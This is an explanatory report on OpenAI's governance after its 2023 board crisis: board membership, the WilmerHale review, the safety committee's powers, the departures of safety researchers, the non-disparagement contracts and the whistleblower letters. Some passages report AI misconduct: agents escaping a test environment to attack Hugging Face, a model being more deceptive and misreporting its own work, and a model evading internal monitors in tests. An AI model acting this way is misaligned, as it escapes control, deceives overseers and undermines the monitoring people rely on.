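People were increasingly reluctant to be associated with effective altruism. Gizmodo observed that many had tried to distance themselves from it after FTX collapsed, and OpenAI's statement about its directors was an example. During the crisis, AI researcher Nick Cammarata posted repeatedly that EA had done him and his friends enormous harm, and one post quickly reached half a million views. It is impossible to say how many others dropped the label because of the OpenAI crisis, since FTX had already given them a reason to.

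Even members of the forum disagreed about whether to call the board members effective altruists. When Altman returned, someone posted the news under a title saying that effective altruists were off the board. Critics called the title tribal and said it implied that only effective altruists could be trusted to care about safety. Others replied that it was true, and that the movement had a legitimate interest in how two of its senior members had performed on such an important board. The author changed the title, partly because they learned that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, had expressed agreement with some EA arguments. Several readers disapproved of the change.

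Criticism of effective altruism also affected people who had never called themselves effective altruists. Effective altruists were among the loudest advocates of limits on AI, as Roberts noted, so an attack on the movement could also serve as an attack on those limits. Spiked complained of effective altruists that politicians, civil servants and think-tanks were "dancing to their mad tunes". Platformer was much more sympathetic and thought the movement had been right to worry early about AI, but it concluded that the affair had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks".

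The "effective altruist" label was still in use two years later, when Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's connections as part of OpenAI's defence against Musk. When Altman testified in May 2026, his explanation of the firing did not depend on the label.

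## The new board and the loss of safety-minded directors

The settlement of November 2023 left OpenAI's charity with three directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, none of whom had worked on AI safety. The board has since grown to eleven. One of its newest members is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the old directors had considered for a seat in 2023. According to Toner, Altman was stalling the appointment of a safety specialist at the time. OpenAI has also promised two state attorneys general that a board committee can stop it from releasing a model. The old directors had relied on the blunter power to dismiss the chief executive.

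### The board at four dates

"Safety-minded" can mean that a director knows a lot about the dangers of AI, or that they are willing to put safety ahead of the company's success. Knowledge is easier to check, so the table below lists the work that directors had done on those dangers. The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024) lists the board's members in March 2024, and OpenAI's *Our structure* lists those who served after the 2025 restructuring.

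| Date | Directors and their fields | Experience of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2023 | Altman (start-ups), Brockman (software engineering), Sutskever (AI research), D'Angelo (software), McCauley (technology, AI education), Toner (AI policy) | Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team; Toner worked on AI policy and strategy; McCauley had ties to the field |
| March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor (software), Summers (economics), Desmond-Hellmann (medicine, philanthropy), Seligman (law), Simo (consumer technology) | No specialist |
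| After the October 2025 restructuring | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter (machine learning), Nakasone (military, cybersecurity), Ogunlesi (infrastructure investment) | Kolter does research on the safety of AI models; Nakasone's experience is in security |
| December 2026 | The same eight, plus Vélez and Vince (banking) and Christiano (AI alignment) | Kolter; Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI; Nakasone in security |

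The third row leaves out Summers, who resigned in November 2025 over his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The last row is accurate only if nobody has joined or left since Christiano's appointment in September 2026.

On a strict count, the board had two safety specialists out of six members before the crisis, none out of seven in March 2024, one out of eight after the restructuring and two out of eleven now. Including McCauley, whose career was in technology, raises the pre-crisis count to three. If safety includes keeping powerful models away from thieves and foreign governments, Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, also belongs on the list, which raises the last two counts to two and three.

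Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is harder to classify. He is known for research on how people can trick AI models into misbehaving and how to make the models harder to trick. He has more technical expertise than Toner or McCauley. But someone whose main fear is that a future system will escape human control may see his field as related to that problem but separate from it, and would feel better represented by Christiano, who has worked on that problem for most of his career.

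Professed concern about AI would be too loose a test of whether a director was safety-minded, since Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Expertise does not guarantee that a director will overrule the chief executive. Sutskever knew more about the technology than any other director, but he changed his mind about dismissing Altman within three days. D'Angelo voted for the dismissal despite having no background in safety. Toner and McCauley had both expertise and a willingness to overrule Altman to some degree, and they were the only directors who both stood by the decision and permanently lost their seats.

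### The WilmerHale inquiry

The departing directors had insisted on an investigation of their allegations, but Altman agreed to a narrower "review" of "recent events". Taylor and Summers insisted on controlling it. Altman had wanted a similar arrangement. When he proposed the board of three to Nadella, he also suggested that "bret handles the investigation".

The new board hired WilmerHale, a law firm that had investigated the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 800 words. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted in a hurry and had not warned key stakeholders, investigated fully or let Altman answer its concerns. It also found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor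 told reporters there had been "a significant breakdown in trust", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

The finding about Altman's conduct means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him, although OpenAI presented the outcome as a vindication. They could still have had good reasons to dismiss him, and the finding about their discretion confirms that they were entitled to. A board may decide to keep a chief executive who has misled it, as the old directors had done for about a year. Readers who assumed that lying to a board would require dismissal were therefore wrong to infer that the lawyers had found no lies. The criticisms of the old board's procedure are stronger, and Sutskever's deposition later supported them.

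Taylor and Summers made up the special committee that oversaw the review, and they recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return. The full board then consisted of the two of them and D'Angelo. When OpenAI announced the result of the review, Altman regained his board seat and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

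OpenAI never published a report, because WilmerHale did not write one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly on the advice of the two directors' personal attorneys. Private companies often avoid written findings to limit their legal liability, but a charity controlled OpenAI, and many of its executives had expected a detailed account. When Uber's board commissioned an investigation of the company in 2017, the law firm released a 13-page summary. Taylor has said that the oral briefings left "no need for a formal written report".

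Six people close to the inquiry have alleged that its design limited transparency. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important people at the company, and others held back because they did not trust the promises of anonymity. One employee said the lawyers asked only about the days around Altman's firing and showed no interest in "the history of his integrity". Some of the lawyers involved have called the review careful and comprehensive, and Taylor has called it thorough and independent. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without a report. However, the employee's complaint is consistent with the narrow remit that Altman had agreed to, and the directors had dismissed him over an accumulation of incidents dating back to 2022.

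Accounts also differ on what later directors were told. Altman has said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". If Altman is wrong, several of the directors now overseeing him joined without hearing the evidence that led their predecessors to dismiss him. Some directors have said that doubts about the review could lead to another one.

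The review did little to reassure the people who had sympathised with the old board. In the effective altruism forum discussion *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one reader concluded that Altman had won "a very strong grip on OpenAI", but that his reputation had suffered greatly. Employees and outsiders who wanted to know what the old directors had held against Altman learned more from Toner's interview that May than from OpenAI's summary.

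### The Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Kolter, who had joined the board that summer, became the committee's chair. A board can usually take back authority it gives a committee, so at this stage the committee's power depended on the directors' willingness to maintain it.

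The restructuring of 2025 gave it a firmer legal basis. OpenAI had first proposed to end the charity's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had similar authority because the charity operates and holds assets in his state. Under pressure from both offices, and from a public campaign by critics and former employees, OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control.

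The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also dropped its old cap on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth $130 billion at the time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out nearly the same terms:

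- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation and not to the company. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.
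- Within a year, at least one more director must sit on the Foundation's board alone.

The committee's clearest power is over releases. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions in developing and deploying models. On a broad reading, this right would let the committee stop a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI. But the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The conditions do not give the committee the power to dismiss an executive.

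The conditions do not specify who can dismiss the committee's members. Under ordinary Delaware corporate law, a board that creates a committee can also change its membership, so the power presumably lies with a majority of the Foundation's directors. The company and its investors cannot remove a member, and Altman has one of the Foundation board's eleven votes. However, nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, more than the six needed for a majority. They could replace Kolter as chair as long as his successor also stayed off the company's board.

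Replacing a troublesome member might not even require OpenAI to warn the attorneys general. The company must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Replacing a member would not change the committee's authority, and whether it would count as a significant change in governance is debatable. A safety committee is in a weak position if its members can lose their seats for using their powers, as happened to most of the directors who voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023.

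The Foundation can also give up its control of the company. Its rights depend on a special class of shares, and under the memorandum the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The attorneys general would get at least 21 days' notice of a change of control.

### Formal powers and safety experience

OpenAI claims that the new structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It justifies its choice of directors largely by their experience running big institutions. When David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation praised them for combining ambitious innovation with "disciplined governance". Such experience addresses a real criticism of the old board, since directors used to crises might have questioned witnesses, prepared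 Microsoft and written a better public statement.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 that she had been concerned after Altman's return because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's lawyers, who called her, had an interest in this answer, but the membership of the March 2024 board supports it. The board had no safety specialist for several months, while OpenAI was losing many of its safety staff.

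Her criticism fits the present board less well, because Kolter and Christiano together have more technical knowledge of AI safety than the three independent directors of 2023 had. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". His appointment repeats the bet that Open Philanthropy made in 2017, though this time no grant came with the seat. It also weakens outside oversight, because Christiano, who remains an adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, will take no part there in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI.

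Unlike Toner and McCauley, Kolter and Christiano also cannot vote on dismissing the chief executive. Under the two-thirds rule in OpenAI's 2025 bylaws, only the company's own directors vote on that decision. The rule that keeps Kolter and Christiano independent of the company's commercial interests limits them to the Foundation's board, so they can observe the company's board but not vote there. The two safety specialists could only try to persuade a majority of the Foundation's board to replace the company's directors with people who might then dismiss the chief executive.

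Critics of the restructuring doubted from the beginning that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of the charity "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The dismissal of Altman was an attempt to do so, but because it failed, it supports Weissman's point more than it refutes it.

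There is now some evidence against him. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign group that had opposed the restructuring, called this encouraging. The record Kolter described compares well with that of the old board, which learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But he did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why, so it is impossible to tell whether the requests made OpenAI give up anything it wanted to keep.

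Not For Private Gain was more worried about how much the committee could see of the company's work. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and in September 2026 the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor had testified at the trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The group also noted that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, and that Kolter was still the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano's appointment has since resolved the last complaint, about a month before the deadline.

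A more basic limit became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pointed out that staff had noticed agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI had not released some of the models involved, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. The chair's right to receive whatever the company's directors receive is of little use when the company does not understand what is happening. Toner and McCauley had struggled with a similar dependence on management, though they blamed Altman for it.

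### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for reporting back to users. OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead.

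On the public evidence, OpenAI's management made this decision, not the Safety and Security Committee. Stanciuc attributes it to OpenAI, and Jain, an employee, explained it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) traces it to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Neither Jain's published remarks nor OpenAI's confirmation names the executive who made the final choice or credits the committee. The committee's members may have asked questions that influenced the outcome, as Kolter says they had done with other models, but there is no sign that they ordered it.

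The episode is good evidence that safety staff inside OpenAI can, at least sometimes, stop a product. Lab-aligned safety people have long argued that this is the advantage of working at a company, and here the researchers' objections apparently led OpenAI to give up a planned launch within weeks. The episode is much weaker evidence about the board. The committee's power is valuable when executives want to release a model and the directors do not, and no such disagreement is known in this case. The power could still have influenced the decision, because managers may drop a model they expect the committee to reject.

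OpenAI had other reasons for caution that month. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive than the last one would have been embarrassing, so the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than it would have been without these pressures.

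The release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September was probably a harder decision. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The committee could have halted the launch even if it had been allowed under every threshold. OpenAI described the new safeguards at length, but did not say in the overview whether the committee had reviewed them or what its members thought.

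## The departures of 2024 and the non-disparagement agreements

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers worked under a board with no specialist in their field. Many left over the following year and at first said little about why. In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatening to take away their shares if they refused.

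### Who left

The table lists eight people who worked on safety or on preparing for AGI. The last column shows whether each person linked their departure to the November 2023 crisis in their best-known statements about leaving.

| Person and work at OpenAI | Left | Main reason given | November 2023 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, Superalignment | Resigned February 2024 | Lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI | Not mentioned |
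| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment | Dismissed April 2024 | OpenAI alleged a leak, which he disputes | Says a lawyer asked what he did during it |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance | Resigned April 2024 | Lost trust in the leadership | Named as a reason |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | Resigned May 2024 | A new project | Not mentioned |
| Jan Leike, Superalignment | Resigned May 2024 | OpenAI's priorities and a shortage of computing power | Not mentioned |
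| Miles Brundage, AGI Readiness | Resigned October 2024 | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Not mentioned |
| Rosie Campbell, AGI Readiness | Resigned late 2024 | No place left for her work | Raised later, in court |
| Steven Adler, safety research | Announced January 2025 | Alarm at the pace of AI development | Not mentioned |

Only Kokotajlo named the crisis as a reason for leaving, and he had been thinking of leaving before it. The argument that the crisis drove the others out rests mostly on timing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* covered the six months after the crisis. Five of the seven came from the Superalignment team, which had only 20 to 30 members, and they included both of its leaders. Fortune (2024) reported that by August the co-founder John Schulman and several more researchers, including Collin Burns and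 Todor Markov, had also left.

Leike's disagreement with OpenAI began before the crisis. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he had written to the old board that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". He announced his resignation with only the words "I resigned", and explained it on 17 May 2024 in a series of posts that Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* reprints. He had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, which fits the period after Altman's return.

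Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. This is hard to take at face value, because he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying six months earlier and went through the accusations again under oath in 2025.

When someone on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety people write, asked Saunders why he had quit, he at first answered "no comment". Months later he told a podcast that he hadn't wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In September 2024 he testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) describes his three years at a company that was raising billions of dollars to build AGI. TechTarget reported that he said he had lost faith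 that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI "by themselves". He also told the senators that, for long periods, employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4.

Those who left later complained less about OpenAI and more about the industry. Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI in what he called his dream job, but wanted to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside", according to Futurism. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), he argued that companies cut corners because their interests differ from society's and because they can't easily prove to one another how safe their systems are. Adler similarly wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that even if one company wanted to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously".

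The two complaints have different remedies. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's distrust of OpenAI's leaders could hope for better leaders or move to another company. If Brundage and Adler were right, an honest chief executive would face much the same pressure to hurry, and only rules binding every company would relieve it.

### The promised computing power

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power over four years. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

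The commitment was less generous than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that share would fall to a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. Mowshowitz quoted the commentator Zack Stein-Perlman, who wondered why anyone thought it was a big commitment.

The team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate its share, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

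About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between revisions, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

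In 2026 the New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew's summary, that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better chips for products. If the figure is right, the team did not get even 5 percent a year. Even if OpenAI's total had doubled since July 2023, 2 percent of the new total would be only 4 percent of the old one. Such a slow start would be compatible with the commitment if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

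Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the November crisis, while one said the team had suffered from it since the beginning. Both could be true. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman came back, and according to Kahn's sources he played no further part in directing the team. He had been its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. So the crisis probably hurt safety research at OpenAI, even if nobody set out to punish the team. Any researchers who had signed the staff letter to protect the promise of computing power still did not receive it after Altman's return.

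### The closing of the two teams

On 17 May, the day Leike published his criticism, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day he and Brockman published a longer answer, which did not mention the 20 percent. They pointed to the work done to release GPT-4 safely and to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing severe risks. They said they would accept delays if a model did not meet their safety standard, and that "empirical understanding" should guide the way forward.

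Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. There is a reasonable case for that change, since researchers who work beside the people building a model can find its faults before release, and executives can easily ignore a separate team. But OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team because it thought the methods that worked on existing models might fail on much more capable ones. Closing the team left OpenAI without a group dedicated to that problem, although Altman and Brockman said the company would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales".

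The AGI Readiness team, which Brundage led, studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI closed it when he left in October 2024. Campbell testified that the team had worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI offered the team's members other jobs, but she saw none in which she could continue this work. She thanked the company in a farewell message for having supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, but testified that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without such work.

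Altman has since told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI ...", as quoted by Tech Brew. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### The exit contract

On the day OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, the news site Vox published an explanation for the departing employees' silence. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that they had to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. On 22 May she published leaked documents that showed how the system worked.

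OpenAI paid many of its staff more in "profit participation units", which work roughly like shares, than in salary. The units "vested" gradually, meaning that employees earned them over time. In most technology companies, vested shares belong to the employee for good. But the papers that OpenAI employees signed when they joined said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. Few people worried about this, because a general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past disputes.

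Departing employees discovered that OpenAI's release also required them never to disparage the company, even on the basis of public information. A former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor might have broken the contract. Signers had to keep the agreement itself secret too. In return, they could keep the units they had already earned.

OpenAI pressed departing employees to decide quickly. In two cases Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days. When an employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

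After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and said instead that he would be unable to sell them. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could sell their units only in tender offers, which were occasional sales it organised. Its documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part. It could therefore keep its promise never to take anyone's vested units and still prevent their owner from getting any money for them indefinitely.

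Kokotajlo also refused when he left in April 2024. He estimated that the units he was giving up made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. He wasn't yet sure what he would say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to criticise it.

Kokotajlo revealed this on LessWrong, in a discussion that began when the user simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders compensate him. The 85 percent figure spread widely on social media, and Piper's first article appeared soon afterwards. simeon_c thought it plausible that the discussion had prompted her reporting, but she has not confirmed it. Some people had left OpenAI earlier without signing the contract, or without receiving it. Kokotajlo seems to have been the first to say publicly what refusing to sign could cost.

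### What Altman knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, Altman admitted that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, in a post reproduced by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

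The documents that Vox published four days later made these statements harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' units, which included several passages giving OpenAI broad power to cancel vested units or stop people selling them. Kwon had signed a letter that required departing employees to sign the release to keep their units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge.

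Altman probably knew, or had at least been told, that the company could cancel vested units, because the documents he signed determined who could own part of OpenAI and the provision was in use for about five years. His signature alone does not prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents written by lawyers. It is less clear that he knew how his staff were using that power against people who left.

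Todor Markov, one of the researchers who left in 2024, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the non-disparagement agreements and his part in them, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration supported Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His accusation nevertheless resembles what the former directors had said about Altman.

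### What OpenAI changed

On 22 May OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and that it was releasing them from their promises not to criticise it, unless those promises were mutual. It apologised, saying the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be". Kokotajlo got his units back, according to simeon_c.

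The release left some gaps. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post of May 2024, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who led research at the evaluation group METR, pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. OpenAI had only sent her an email. Another former employee was free to criticise OpenAI but not to mention that the agreement had existed, and had to ask permission to say so. OpenAI said it expected former employees to remain able to sell their units on equal terms "regardless of where they work", but it did not explicitly promise to treat its critics equally.

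Mutual agreements also remained in force. Piper wrote in the same discussion that Sutskever had one, and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too. She was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone else, although people who had left before 2019 might have to ask to be released.

### What the silence had hidden

Before May 2024, OpenAI's defenders could point out that hundreds of people had worked at the company and left without denouncing it. These former employees knew more about OpenAI than its independent critics in AI safety did, so their silence seemed to count against the critics. The non-disparagement agreement made that silence almost meaningless, because former employees could praise OpenAI freely but could lose a fortune by criticising it.

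Suppose 100 people leave the company, 40 of them think it is reckless, and 20 of those would say so publicly if they were free to. If non-disparagement agreements silence all but one of the 20, outsiders who don't know about the agreements will think serious doubts are rare.

Nobody knows how many people signed, but *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 might have. It listed some of these possible signers who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the British one. The post argued that people could hardly evaluate AI companies while under a secret obligation not to criticise one of them. It invited former employees who were free of the contract to say so, which would make the others' silence more informative. Several of the people it first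 listed replied that they had never signed.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed a non-disparagement agreement, thought the post exaggerated the effect. He called the contracts "highly inappropriate", but said that suing over one would have looked terrible for OpenAI, and that most of these jobs did not involve criticising companies in public. Some signers might not have noticed the clause. Another commenter replied that outsiders could not tell whether an official was staying quiet out of conviction or because of a contract. This argument is stronger for public officials, because people need to be able to trust an evaluator's judgement without knowing the evaluator's private motives.

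In the discussion that simeon_c started, one participant said that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify someone from leading AI safety work, especially in policy. Another defended ordinary confidentiality agreements but thought secret promises not to criticise were much worse. People working independently on AI safety now had a reason to doubt colleagues who had worked at OpenAI, including some who had only signed the same papers as everyone else.

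The contract may also have weakened the old board in November 2023. The directors badly needed people who could support their account of Altman. Former employees were natural candidates because they no longer depended on him for their jobs, but many would have risked their savings by speaking. It is impossible to say whether their testimony would have changed the staff's minds in a single weekend. After the departures, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested that it had been easier in November to see the firing as ordinary corporate politics.

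Saunders went from "no comment" to testifying before the Senate, and other former employees signed public appeals from June 2024 onward. Both fit the view that the contract had suppressed criticism. But Barnes said the threat to her money had never influenced her, and that she had always assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, three other things did more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements covered whatever they had seen inside a company. Companies could also retaliate informally, for example by making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers preferred to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI's new exit papers did not remove any of these pressures.

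## Former employees and outside critics, 2024 to 2025

On 22 May 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticize the company. On 4 June, some of them published a letter asking for much more freedom to speak. Over the next year, former employees joined lawyers, academics and campaigners in opposing OpenAI's lobbying and its plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. They agreed on most of their aims but not on whether to help Elon Musk, and OpenAI later used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from several of their allies.

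### Two letters from former staff

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), a letter published on 4 June, asked AI companies to protect employees who speak up about risks. Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

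The signers made four demands of every leading AI company:

- It should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested shares.
- It should give employees an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It should let employees raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

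OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand by dropping its non-disparagement clauses. The last demand was the most ambitious, because a company cannot easily let each employee decide which secrets to publish. The signers accepted that once a company had a good anonymous process, employees should use it before publishing anything. They could not force any company to agree, and none seems to have adopted all four principles.

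The signers also wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. OpenAI's charity was the best-known such structure, and its directors had lost their contest with Altman six months earlier, though the signers did not mention the events of November 2023. They thought that until governments supervised the companies properly, employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account.

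Two of the signers soon applied this argument to SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful AI models. On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. The next day, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, urged Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the state legislature to pass it.

They argued that OpenAI had already promised the White House and other governments that it would do most of what the bill required, and that the bill would let the public check whether it kept those promises. They dismissed the fear that developers would leave California, since the bill applied to anyone doing business there. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat about the European Union's AI Act and had not left Europe.

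Saunders and Kokotajlo also listed OpenAI's lapses, including the early release of GPT-4 in India and a security breach. They linked to press reports for most of these. That was prudent, because their confidentiality agreements still covered much of what they had seen, but it meant they contributed little new evidence. They mainly added their credibility as people who had joined OpenAI to make AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it.

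They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested to SB 1047, but praised the company for raising specific concerns and then concluding that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### Whether to side with Musk

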